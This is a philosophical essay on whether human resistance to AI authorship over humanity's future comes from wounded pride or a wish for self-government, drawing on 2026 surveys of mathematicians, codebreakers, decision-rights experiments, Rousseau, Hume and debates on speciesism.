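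In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude after about six weeks. Mathematicians had tried to settle this conjecture about prime numbers for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean confirmed the proof was correct before people understood how it worked.

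Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems, an image that recalls the Copernican story. He also wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. That is a different loss, because most mathematicians were never close to being the best but could still prove things that nobody else had.

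### What young mathematicians feared losing

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 mathematicians from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

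The main percentages come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
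| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Just over three-quarters of respondents would also be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, with 86 "very unhappy" and only six "very happy". But mathematicians have long disliked it when a rival publishes first, and Brandenberger and colleagues didn't ask how respondents would feel if another person had solved the problem. Any of the unfavourable answers could also come from either wounded pride or worry about making a living.

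The written answers give more evidence about motives. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of them, chosen at random. Many concern jobs and money. One respondent pictured an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and didn't trust administrators to choose well. Another said most of their anxiety came from not knowing whether they would find a job. Careers came up so often partly because the questionnaire had a whole section on them.

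Others feared for their understanding of mathematics. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. They could walk across and trust every plank, but had never touched the rock in the valley and so didn't know why the bridge had to be there. Someone else admitted that letting AI explain difficult arguments was "making me stupider".

Taking part also mattered to people for its own sake. A respondent who had used AI to answer several research questions was excited to see the answers but missed the struggle, which had been fun. Another had written papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and said the results were nice and helped their CV, "but I am not proud of them". This respondent cares about pride, but that pride comes from doing the work, so it would also be missing if a friend had supplied the proofs.

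Respondents mentioned rank less often, and usually meant rank among people. One whose professors kept sending AI proofs to check found it insulting to be reduced from a collaborator to a "machine checker". Another asked how hiring committees would know that they were smart if AI could reproduce their papers. A few wrote that human effort would stop mattering, but hardly anyone complained that AI now outranked humanity. Respondents weren't asked directly whether they minded being outranked, and that is embarrassing to admit unprompted.

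One result does fit the wounded-pride explanation. According to DeepTech, respondents most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty as their favourite aspects of mathematics, with solving problems third. Brandenberger and colleagues also asked about a future in which people's main creative task would be "proof digestion", meaning everything that helps the community understand a proof after someone has checked it. This job ought to suit people who care most about understanding, yet more than half rejected it. One respondent likewise criticised colleagues who wanted to quit because AI was better at research, finding this inconsistent with the belief that mathematics is beautiful in itself. This respondent admitted to being fairly mediocre, and so perhaps had less status to lose.

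Several answers suggest reasons other than pride for rejecting the job. People who think they understand a proof only by finding it themselves would not expect to understand much by digesting one. Some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for the work. Pride may still explain some of the refusals, but the survey can't show how many.

The survey is also a poor guide to mathematicians in general. People chose whether to take part, often after seeing it on a mailing list or in a group chat, and those most upset by AI had the most reason to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an "informal temperature check". One respondent was not worried about losing first place because they thought AI could not do original research, which is plain denial. Another was relaxed and "just wanted to know" the answer, whatever its source.

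### Whether mathematicians changed what they valued

According to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, graduate students and senior mathematicians at a conference in Utah were in effect asking how to "join the resistance" to AI. One survey respondent had no moral objection to trained mathematicians using AI ethically, but would gladly press a switch to shut these tools down because of their effects elsewhere. The respondent's reason for wanting to stop AI was evidently not the standing of mathematicians.

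On 11 September, Tao published the best-known protest, a declaration by 25 Fields medalists including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), they object that AI companies treat solved problems as the goal, when mathematicians use them as a proxy for understanding.

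This could be social creativity. Having lost at proving theorems, mathematicians may be deciding that theorems were never the point. But the mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that their real job was to advance human understanding. Universities, however, still hired and promoted people mainly for proving a theorem first until the end of August, according to the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann, whom DeepTech quotes. Mathematicians therefore seem to be giving more weight to a value they already held, and AI has given them a strong motive to do so.

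In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose replacing an "ownership culture", which rewards priority and publications, with one that rewards understanding and judgement. They would judge job candidates more by talks and discussion. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026), a British undergraduate, thinks that ego and beauty have been intertwined in mathematics for centuries and that AI is separating them. If so, the next few years should show how many people stay for the beauty, although a shortage of jobs may drive out people who would have stayed.

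Others have carried on. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool and has used it to prove new theorems and proofread exams. He adds that this is his view at his stage of career. The graduate students face the same technology without an established career, which is a reason to think that much of their distress comes from insecurity.

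### Codebreakers without careers at stake

Hobbyists who solve old ciphers don't do it for a living, so fear for their jobs can't explain their reactions to AI. Agence France-Presse interviewed some of them for *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. People using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on it since mid-September. He was excited to see the solutions but had mixed feelings because AI seemed to have found them so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

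That remark shows that losing first place can hurt even when no salary depends on it, but not that the hurt is about rank. A codebreaker who is much worse than the best in the world can still feel useful as long as there are ciphers nobody else has got round to, and AI took away that supply. The remark also reached the reporter second-hand, from one unnamed person.

Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, had no such regrets. He spent six hours using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement". He had needed to learn very little about codebreaking, so he had no hard-won skill that AI could devalue. Nobody in the story tried to stop the use of AI. Tomokiyo carried on, and helped Church by checking his solution.

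### Who still made the decisions

After Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, chess players were in much the same position as the people in Turing's radio talk. Machines had outdone them, but they were still in charge. Kasparov certainly suffered, but the millions who took up chess afterwards don't seem to have felt humbled enough to stay away. Chess is a narrow skill, though, and people could tell themselves it had little to do with wisdom, which would be harder with a machine that outthought them at everything.

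Chess still has a human world champion because tournaments exclude machines. A program can play any number of games without leaving fewer for people to play, but once it has proved a conjecture or read a cipher, nobody else can be the first to do so. This could explain why mathematicians and codebreakers seem to have taken their loss harder than club chess players did, even if they care no more about humanity's rank. Government is more like mathematics in this respect. A country has one set of laws at a time, so if AI wrote them, people couldn't run a separate human government alongside, as they run human chess tournaments.

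Chess and Go players' acceptance of stronger machines suggests that being outranked isn't enough to turn most people against AI. But it is weak evidence of whether they would let AI govern them, because no machine in these cases gained authority over anyone. AlphaGo had no power over Lee after beating him.

Some of the young mathematicians felt they were losing their say, and they blamed other people. One objected to talk of "a wave of progress happening to us", when individuals and companies were making the decisions. Another feared that accountants and administrators would settle the future of mathematics without consulting mathematicians. Both complaints would apply even if the machines were mediocre.

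## Whether people want to rank first or to govern themselves

Chess players lost first place to machines but kept control of their own lives. Someone who wants humanity to keep deciding its future might mind losing either first place or control. The two losses are easy to confuse because AI seems able to gain first place or control only if people lose it. Economists call goods that not everyone can have "positional", but a person can compete for one without caring about status.

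### Goods that growth can't supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. Factories can make more washing machines every year, but the supply of Old Masters is fixed and any organisation has few top positions. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that growth could never satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions.

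Hirsch didn't define "positional good" exactly, and later writers have used the term in different ways. According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. The economist Robert Frank means goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean goods whose value to their owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution. A good lawyer, for instance, is worth less to a litigant whose opponent has a better one.

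Seashore is positional in Hirsch's sense because there is only so much coast, but people may want to live there just for the swimming. Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply is enough to make people compete, even if nobody cares about status. Two families can bid against each other for the last house by the sea without either wanting to look down on the other. Similarly, people may compete with AI for control without being vain.

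### Rousseau's two kinds of self-love

In a note to his *Discourse on the Origin and Foundations of Inequality among Men* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi*, or love of oneself, is the natural feeling that makes every animal look after its own preservation. *Amour-propre*, often translated as pride or vanity, is "only a relative sentiment, artificial and born in Society", and it makes each person think more highly of himself than of anyone else.

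Rousseau imagined that the earliest humans lived alone and had no *amour-propre*, because they never compared themselves with one another. A man whose food was taken by someone stronger would be sad to lose it but would see the theft as a natural event, not an insult. Later, people began to gather in front of their huts to sing and dance. Each wanted the others to look at him, and the best singers and the strongest men won the most regard. From then on, the victim of an injury also saw contempt in it, and often found the contempt harder to bear than the harm.

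A person with only *amour de soi* would not object to an AI government that kept them safe and well, but a person with *amour-propre* might feel insulted by it. Rousseau's contrast doesn't cover every motive, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* identifies his main concern as how people can stay free when they depend on one another. Someone could want that freedom without feeling endangered or insulted.

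Commentators traditionally took *amour-propre* to be a wholly bad passion for superiority. In *Rousseau on Amour-Propre*, the philosopher Nicholas Dent argues instead that the best rank it directs people to claim is "man's estate", the position of a human being among others, and that claiming this rank rules out subjecting anyone else. Rousseau writes that once people had the idea of consideration, each one claimed a right to it. Everybody can have such a right at once, so the passage gives Dent some support. But Rousseau also thought that *amour-propre* overwhelmingly tends to take destructive forms, and some scholars have resisted the more favorable reading.

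If Dent is right, someone moved by *amour-propre* could refuse AI authorship because it treats adults like children. They would be defending their dignity without claiming to be better than the AI. This does not settle whether such pride is fitting.

### Four things people might want

The wish for human authorship could be any of four wishes, or a mixture of them.

| What people want | Is it positional? | What would satisfy them |
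|---|---|---|
| To be the cleverest | Yes, since only one can be first | A world where nothing outthinks them, whoever governs |
| To be the most powerful | Yes, for the same reason | More power than AI or anyone else has |
| To be recognised as equals | No, since everyone can be an equal | Others accepting that they count and can make claims |
| To make their own decisions | Not in private matters, but partly in shared ones | The final say over their own affairs |

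Pagano's *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development* defines positional goods more strictly than Hirsch does, as goods that one person can have only if somebody else has a negative amount. Robinson Crusoe has no status or power while he is alone on his island. Once Friday arrives, Crusoe can have both, but only because Friday becomes his inferior and obeys him. Pagano adds that "if everybody can be somebody, nobody can be somebody". That is true of prestige but not of equal recognition, because one citizen's right to a hearing doesn't require another citizen to lack it.

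An AI government could respect people without treating them as equals. *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (Anderson, 2024) distinguishes hierarchies of power, esteem, and standing, which is how much weight others give to a person's interests. In some patriarchal societies, the wives of wealthy men have considerable esteem and standing but are powerless in relation to their husbands. A benevolent AI might put all of humanity in that position by admiring people's art and looking after their health while making every decision itself. That could satisfy people who want esteem, but not those who think equals should share authority.

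The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whom Anderson discusses, argued that nomadic hunter-gatherers join forces to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them. He quoted another anthropologist's summary that every man wants power over others, but that those who can't get it "prefer to be equal". On this account, people demand equality partly because they can't dominate. But Boehm also thought that people want personal autonomy, and so resent having to submit even when they judge it prudent. People can feel this resentment without wanting to rule.

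### When two agents can't both decide

One person's choice of career usually leaves everyone else free to choose theirs, but a decision about a shared future applies to everyone. If a country's people and an AI disagree about whether to dam a river, one side has to give way. The final say is therefore in fixed supply, which makes it positional in Hirsch's sense.

But people can want the final say without caring how they compare with anyone. Suppose two parents insist on choosing their daughter's school, although her grandmother is cleverer than they are and knows more about schools. They want more power over this decision than she has, but they needn't think less of her or want anyone to admire them for winning.

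Wanting the final say over one's own affairs is also a more limited aim than wanting supremacy. A colony that seeks independence wants to make its own laws, and it can do so while remaining much weaker than the empire it leaves. People can also share the final say, as voters do. An AI might have one vote among many, or authority over only some matters, so humanity might lose only part of the final say.

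Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, distinguish power from self-government more exactly. A person has freedom when their own preferences cause what happens to them, and power when their preferences cause what happens to someone else. They experience interference when someone else's preferences cause what happens to them. The test for freedom is whether the person would have got something different if they had wanted something different.

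By this test, people would keep their freedom under an AI that carried out whatever they collectively wanted, because the future would change if their wishes did. They would lose it under an AI that followed its own idea of what was good, even if that idea happened to match theirs. Someone who objects to interference can be content with the obedient AI, but someone who wants to write the laws, not just get laws they like, would reject both.

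### Four possible worlds

A simple model shows which choices would reveal whether someone cares more about rank or authorship. Let rank be 1 if humans are the cleverest beings on earth and 0 if they aren't. Let authorship be 1 if humans decide their own future and 0 if they don't. A person's score for a world is:

w1 × rank + w2 × authorship

The weights w1 and w2 measure how much the person cares about rank and authorship. Suppose a status-seeker has weights of 0.8 for rank and 0.2 for authorship, while a self-governor has the reverse.

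| World | Rank | Authorship | Status-seeker's score | Self-governor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supremacy: people are the cleverest and decide | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brilliant adviser: AI is cleverer but people decide | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dull ruler: people are cleverer but a program decides | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Brilliant ruler: AI is cleverer and decides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dull ruler is the least familiar of these. We might imagine that an earlier generation entrusted its laws and budgets to a mediocre but reliable program that nobody can now overrule.

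The status-seeker and the self-governor both like human supremacy best and the brilliant ruler least, so we can't tell which motive someone has when they say they would rather keep human supremacy than live under a superintelligent AI. We can tell from their choice between the brilliant adviser and the dull ruler, because the status-seeker prefers the dull ruler and the self-governor prefers the adviser.

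People are unlikely to face that choice, but two more realistic ones also separate the status-seeker from the self-governor. Suppose a brilliant adviser would bring medical cures worth 0.5 on the same scale. The status-seeker would refuse to build it, because 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 is less than the 1.0 they already have, while the self-governor would agree to build it, because 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 is more.

Now suppose the adviser exists, and that letting it govern would bring further benefits worth 0.5. The status-seeker would hand over power, since keeping it is worth only 0.2 to them. The self-governor would refuse, since keeping it is worth 0.8 to them. So the status-seeker resists the invention of superior AI but gives up power fairly easily, and the self-governor does the opposite.

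This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the wounded-pride explanation. In the hard case, AI is already cleverer than people, and people can't regain first place by refusing to let it govern. Someone who cared only about being the cleverest would gain nothing by refusing. A defender of the explanation could reply that people care about ranking first in power and can bear being less clever than AI as long as it doesn't rule them. In that case, handing over authorship also means losing rank, and the four worlds no longer separate the wish to rank first from the wish to self-govern.

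A fifth world can separate them. Suppose astronomers discover a species far cleverer and more powerful than humanity, but too distant ever to reach the earth. Humanity now ranks second in both intelligence and power, but it still makes every decision that it made before. Someone who wanted only self-government has therefore lost nothing, unlike someone who wanted supremacy of either kind.

People might take the news calmly and still care about status, because they may compare themselves only with those they meet. Rousseau thought that *amour-propre* arose from living close to others. A better test would suppose that the species' music and science reached the earth every day and were far better than human work.

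The species must also be unable to interfere. If it could arrive next week, humanity would govern itself only as long as the species allowed. Anderson treats power that is unaccountable to the people subject to it as a mark of domination, so someone who wants humanity to govern itself would have reason to object even if the species never came.

### Wanting power for protection

People can also want relative power because it keeps them safe. Pagano uses national security as an example. Everyone in a country benefits from its strong army, but the same army may make people in a rival country less safe. Each country then tries to be stronger than the other, which may lead to a wasteful arms race. Citizens with no national pride could still want their country to have the stronger army.

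People have a similar reason to want bargaining power. Duvenaud told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks governments have served their citizens largely because they needed them. If machines did the work and people lived on state payments, citizens could improve their position only by campaigning for larger payments. They would also have to compete for resources with artificial beings that might seem more deserving.

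In the same interview, with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said it would be scary to be the "useless head of state" of a machine economy that one didn't understand. Someone who mainly wanted honour might accept the position, since a head of state has the highest formal rank in the country, but Duvenaud worries that a person with a title and no real power is vulnerable.

Someone who cares about neither rank nor authorship can still want power because it makes good treatment more likely. Suppose people have a 95% chance of being well treated if they keep the final say and an 85% chance if they give it up. A person who cares only about good treatment will want to keep the final say. If the figures were reversed, the same person would give it up without regret.

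In the hard case, the AI is certain to treat people well, so they no longer need to refuse AI authorship to protect themselves. Protection is still a reason to refuse for anyone who doubts that such certainty is possible or would last. It therefore explains resistance in the actual dispute much better than it explains refusal by someone who really accepts the stipulations.

### What people pay for and what they admit

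The weights in the example are invented, and people may not reveal their real ones when asked. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, point out that refusing a good outcome just because somebody else chose it can look childish. People therefore have a reason to pretend that they object to the outcome itself. Someone who wants self-government might claim to fear that AI will do harm, and someone who wants to rank first might claim to want self-government because it sounds more respectable.

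Experiments that measure what people will pay for give better evidence. In experiments by Bartling, Fehr and Herz (*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2013), a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to find out why. In their experiment, one player bid for the right to make a choice that would affect both players' payments. They varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference this right gave, so that they could estimate the value of each. On average, people valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payments. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of between 56% and 77% of participants, depending on the analysis. There was only weak evidence that participants enjoyed power.

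Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people in France and Japan value decision rights out of a desire for independence from others, power or self-reliance, and found that only self-reliance mattered significantly. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, found that a substantial fraction of people would accept less money to have power over others.

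Even people who want power may partly want control. In research by M. Ena Inesi and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people with plenty of choice sought power less. Together, these results suggest that many people want control for reasons other than dominating anyone, although some do enjoy power. But the economic experiments involved decisions about small payments, not about who governs a society. Neri and Rommeswinkel also acknowledge that the desire for power seen in politics may be a desire for status.

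Lübbecke and Schnedler came closest to isolating a wish for authorship. Their participants worked on a logic puzzle and learned whether their answer was correct. Another person, who didn't know whether the answer was correct, could pay to submit the right solution for them. Participants could then pay €0.10 to insist on their own answer. Those who had solved the puzzle gained no money by paying, because the two answers were the same and either would earn the bonus.

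About 25% of them paid to refuse help when the helper would find out. When the helper wouldn't find out, about 14% paid, which was still more than the researchers would expect from mistakes alone. Some people apparently wanted to be the author of the solution even if nobody knew, while others wanted someone to see them refuse. Lübbecke and Schnedler note that using a robot as the helper would have removed the motive to send it a message. But people who refuse AI in public have a human audience, so they may still want to be seen refusing.

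Even payments can't show whether someone values authorship for itself or for the rank they think it gives them. Lübbecke and Schnedler also mention Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In an exit poll, the most important reason people gave for voting to leave was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. A voter who put a high weight on authorship might give that answer, but a voter who mainly missed Britain's days as a great power could also have given it sincerely.

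## Whether pride in one's species is fitting or a vice

Even if pride in humanity makes people refuse AI authorship, a critic still has to say what is wrong with that pride. It might be based on a mistaken view of humanity, or it might be a bad thing to feel.

Fischer (2013) explains in *Pride and Moral Responsibility* that being unfitting and being a vice are separate faults. An emotion is fitting if its object is as the emotion presents it. Fear presents a spider as a threat, so it fits a venomous spider but not a harmless one. A fitting emotion can still do harm. For example, fear of public speaking can ruin a speech even if the speaker has good reason to be afraid.

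### What pride requires

In *Of Pride and Humility*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume sets out two conditions for pride, using the example of a man who is vain about his beautiful house. The house must have some good quality, such as beauty, and it must be connected to the man, who owns it or designed it. He takes no pride in a stranger's beautiful house, or in a house of his own that has no good qualities. The connection must also be close, which is why everyone at a feast can enjoy it but normally only the host is proud of it.

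Hume was describing when people feel pride, not when they ought to. But his conditions also make a good test of whether pride is fitting. The thing must really have worth, and the person must really have a close enough tie to it.

In a later work, Hume wrote that whatever we are proud of "must, in some manner, belong to us". The philosopher Gabriele Taylor developed this idea in *Pride, Shame, and Guilt* (1985), which Fischer discusses in detail in *Why Are You Proud of That?* (2020). For Taylor, belonging includes a house belonging to me, my belonging to a team, and my grandfather and me belonging to the same family. She adds that proud people see what they are proud of as better than they, or others, were entitled to expect.

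Fischer objects that "belonging" in this broad sense excludes almost nothing, since it would let him be proud of living in the same world as Mark Rothko's paintings. He suggests instead that people are proud of things that show they are living up to their own ideals, and that this pride is fitting only if those ideals are worth having.

### Newton and the unnamed farmer

Isaac Newton worked out the laws of motion, and thousands of years earlier unknown farmers turned wild grasses into wheat. Both achievements clearly have worth, but it is unclear whether a living person is connected to them closely enough for pride to be fitting, since nobody alive helped with either.

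Some philosophers think this makes the pride a mistake. Henry Sidgwick thought that pride in advantages we did nothing to earn rests on an absurd view of merit. Norvin Richards compares such advantages to a lovely view from a hillside. A walker can enjoy the view, but it would be odd to take pride in it. Fischer replies with a Dolly Parton song about a coat her mother sewed for her from rags. Parton didn't make the coat, but her pride in it makes sense because it showed that she had a loving and talented mother, which mattered to who she was.

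The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of pride. Morgan-Knapp (2019), in *Comparative Pride*, distinguishes achievement-pride, which requires deserving some credit for something, from identity-pride, which requires only identifying with it. A physics teacher who sees herself as passing on human discoveries can take identity-pride in Newton's laws, though no living person can sensibly take achievement-pride in them.

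Someone who never thinks about humanity until a machine beats it has a weaker claim to pride in being human. Fischer discusses Kristján Kristjánsson's example of a castaway who decides on a whim to support the San Francisco 49ers and then says he is proud of their victories. Kristjánsson doubts that this is pride, because the castaway has done nothing to become part of the group. Nobody does anything to join humanity either, but the same is true of a family, and people usually take pride in their families because they share a life with them. Most people's ties to humanity are much looser.

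Humanity's size is a further problem for pride in one's species. In *Limitations of this system*, Hume says that the cause of pride must be "peculiar to ourselves, or at least common to us with a few persons". People who recover from an illness are delighted to be healthy but seldom vain about it, because so many others are healthy too. Everyone alive has much the same tie to the first farmers, so nobody can stand out by claiming it. AI may change this by giving humanity an outsider to compare itself with, which could both strengthen and threaten pride in the species.

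But Hume's point about rarity concerns how strongly people feel pride, not whether that pride is fitting. He admits that goods common to all mankind may be better than those people prize for being rare. Everyone can claim a share in the domestication of wheat, for example, but that doesn't make it less of an achievement.

People's ties to AI might let them take pride in what it does. Engineers built AI systems using vast amounts of human writing, so the proofs those systems find could belong to humanity in Taylor's broad sense, much as a daughter's medal belongs to her family. People who are proud of humanity might then have no need to feel humbled when AI outdoes them.

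Anyone who takes pride in humanity's achievements should also accept a tie to its crimes. Hume noticed that a person's country or family can cause either pride or "humility", his word for the painful opposite of pride. If I am connected to Newton closely enough to be proud of him, I am connected to slave traders closely enough to be ashamed of them, though not guilty, since I did nothing wrong myself. A person who says that "we" discovered gravity but "they" ran the slave ships identifies with humanity only when it suits him. Being able to feel ashamed of humanity is therefore some evidence that a person's attachment to it is secure and not a form of collective narcissism.

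### Achievement, superiority and self-government

People who are proud of humanity may be proud of its achievements, its superiority to everything else, or its self-government, and AI affects these kinds of pride differently.

| Pride in | Does it fit once AI outdoes people? | Does it fit under AI authorship? |
|---|---|---|
| What people have achieved | Yes | Yes |
| Being the most intelligent | No | Only if the AI in charge, and every other AI, is less intelligent than people |
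| Governing ourselves | Yes | No |

Morgan-Knapp argues that pride in superiority is never fitting, even when the superiority is real. His main example is Claire Tuggle, who in 2015 set an American record for girls aged ten and under by swimming the 200-yard freestyle in 1:58.20. She trained hard and swam superbly, and she should be proud of that. But the record also depended on every other girl swimming more slowly, which wasn't her doing.

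The record also adds nothing to the worth of her swim. Morgan-Knapp imagines that Claire had been born prematurely and so swam the same race a few days after turning eleven. She would not have set a record or made that year's top 100 for her new age group, yet her swim would have been just as good. He argues that the other girls were slower because they lacked the physique or the coaching, didn't try, or had bad luck, and that there is nothing admirable about beating people who are slower for any of these reasons.

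On this account, people have no reason to be less proud of Newton when an AI can do physics better, just as Claire has no reason to be less proud when a faster girl comes along. AI takes away only the pride in being superior, which wasn't fitting in the first place.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that an achievement deserves pride only if it is excellent, and that excellence depends largely on how well others do. A sprinter, for example, is judged against other sprinters of her time. If AI sets the new standard in mathematics, perhaps no human proof will be excellent any more. Morgan-Knapp answers that we can judge a performance without comparing people, because a faster swim is simply a better swim. D'Arms and Jacobson also allow for different comparison classes. We don't judge sprinters against motorcycles, and it isn't obvious that we must judge mathematicians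 against AI.

AI can still leave people with fewer new things to be proud of. The young mathematician who wrote up AI's proofs and wasn't proud of them had lost a chance to achieve something. That is a real loss, but it doesn't make anyone's earlier achievements less worthy of pride.

Pride in self-government is different because it is pride in making one's own decisions. A woman of thirty can be proud of running her own life even if her mother would run it better. A cleverer AI doesn't stop humanity from making its own decisions, but AI authorship would. People also have a closer tie to their self-government than to Newton, at least if they vote, campaign or serve on juries. People who live under a dictator have much less self-government to be proud of.

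However, this pride can't show that people should go on governing themselves. To be proud of something is to see it as having worth, so the pride is fitting only if self-government has worth for some other reason. Someone who thinks only good results matter will say that it doesn't, and that people are proud of a mere habit.

### The case for calling it a vice

Pride in being the cleverest gives people a motive to deny evidence that they aren't. In the experiments described earlier, Wang found that people who felt AI threatened their identity denied that it was competent. A person who makes a habit of this will misjudge AI when accuracy is important.

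Pride in superiority can also encourage contempt for other minds. Morgan-Knapp points out that such pride involves being glad that others fall short. Freud thought human conceit had led people to deny that animals could reason, and someone with the same conceit might refuse to look at evidence that an AI system can suffer.

Proud people may also refuse help that they need. Aristotle, who admired pride, thought the properly proud man is ashamed to receive benefits, because receiving them is the mark of an inferior. A patient who rejects a correct diagnosis because a machine made it could die as a result. But Grundke's participants were no less willing to work with a machine that had beaten them, so this reluctance may be less common than the argument implies.

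These are good objections to pride in superiority, but they barely apply to pride in achievement or self-government. A person can be proud that humans bred wheat and still admit that AI is better at breeding it. Fischer thinks proud people often offend us by their sense of entitlement, as when someone brags about an ancestor and expects praise for it. He blames this entitlement on bad character or offensive beliefs about hierarchy, not on pride itself.

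### Proper pride and servility

Too little pride can also be a fault. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a virtue called greatness of soul, which belongs to people who think they deserve great things and are right. Vain people claim more than they deserve, and small-souled people claim less. Aristotle thought smallness of soul was more common and worse than vanity.

Aristotle's virtue of pride depends on merit, so people whom AI outclasses can take little comfort in it. In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill describes servility, a fault that doesn't depend on merit. Hill's Self-Deprecator lets others take advantage of him because he thinks his failings give him no right to complain. He may be correct about his failings, but he mistakenly thinks he has to earn his basic rights by being good at things.

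People would make the same mistake if they argued that humanity has no standing to object to AI rule because AI is so much wiser. They could accept that AI is wiser, which is simple humility, and still think the decision is theirs. But Hill doesn't consider someone servile if they understand their rights and choose to defer for a good reason, so a country that knowingly handed some decisions to an AI to save lives needn't be servile either. Hill was also writing about the rights of individuals, so he doesn't establish that humanity as a whole has a right to decide its future.

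### The charge of speciesism

Some critics accuse people who favour humans of speciesism, as the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly did with Elon Musk. The charge is unjust partiality, not vanity, since a person could think very little of humanity and still always put human interests first, and a vain person could treat other species fairly.

The philosopher Peter Singer made the term "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), though he credited it to Richard Ryder. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says this bias parallels those behind racism and sexism in important respects.

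The best-known reply comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He argues that people can favour humans without believing that humans matter more to the universe. Nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, because it has no point of view, but human beings are "more important to us". Williams also thinks this attitude differs from racism, because racists who had to justify themselves invented facts about the people they mistreated, whereas "it's a human being" is reason enough to try to rescue someone from a burning building.

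Williams ends with a story that closely resembles the hard case about AI. Benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies do need to be run by them, and that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle and others resist. Williams says the resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. He then supposes that the aliens wisely conclude that the universe would be better without us, and asks, "Which side are you on?"

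*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide that humanity had to be removed. But he says that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instinct and accept it.

Julian Savulescu, another critic, argues that species is an arbitrary category because it depends on chromosomes or on who can interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and thinks we wouldn't much care. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. That seems right, but it makes the concept harder to use against AI. If silicon neighbours can count as human because they share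 our lives, an AI that came to share our lives to the same degree might eventually count too.

Williams shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense without a belief in human superiority, which distinguishes it from vanity, but not that the loyalty is justified. The philosopher Ned Hettinger, in his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, objects that partiality always needs a justification, because people are also loyal to their race or sex, and we have to say which loyalties are acceptable.

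Williams mentions that many people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humanity dominates the other animals, and loyalty to it has helped to excuse factory farms. Under a superintelligent AI, humanity would be the subordinate group, and loyalty to it would look more like that of a small nation resisting an empire.

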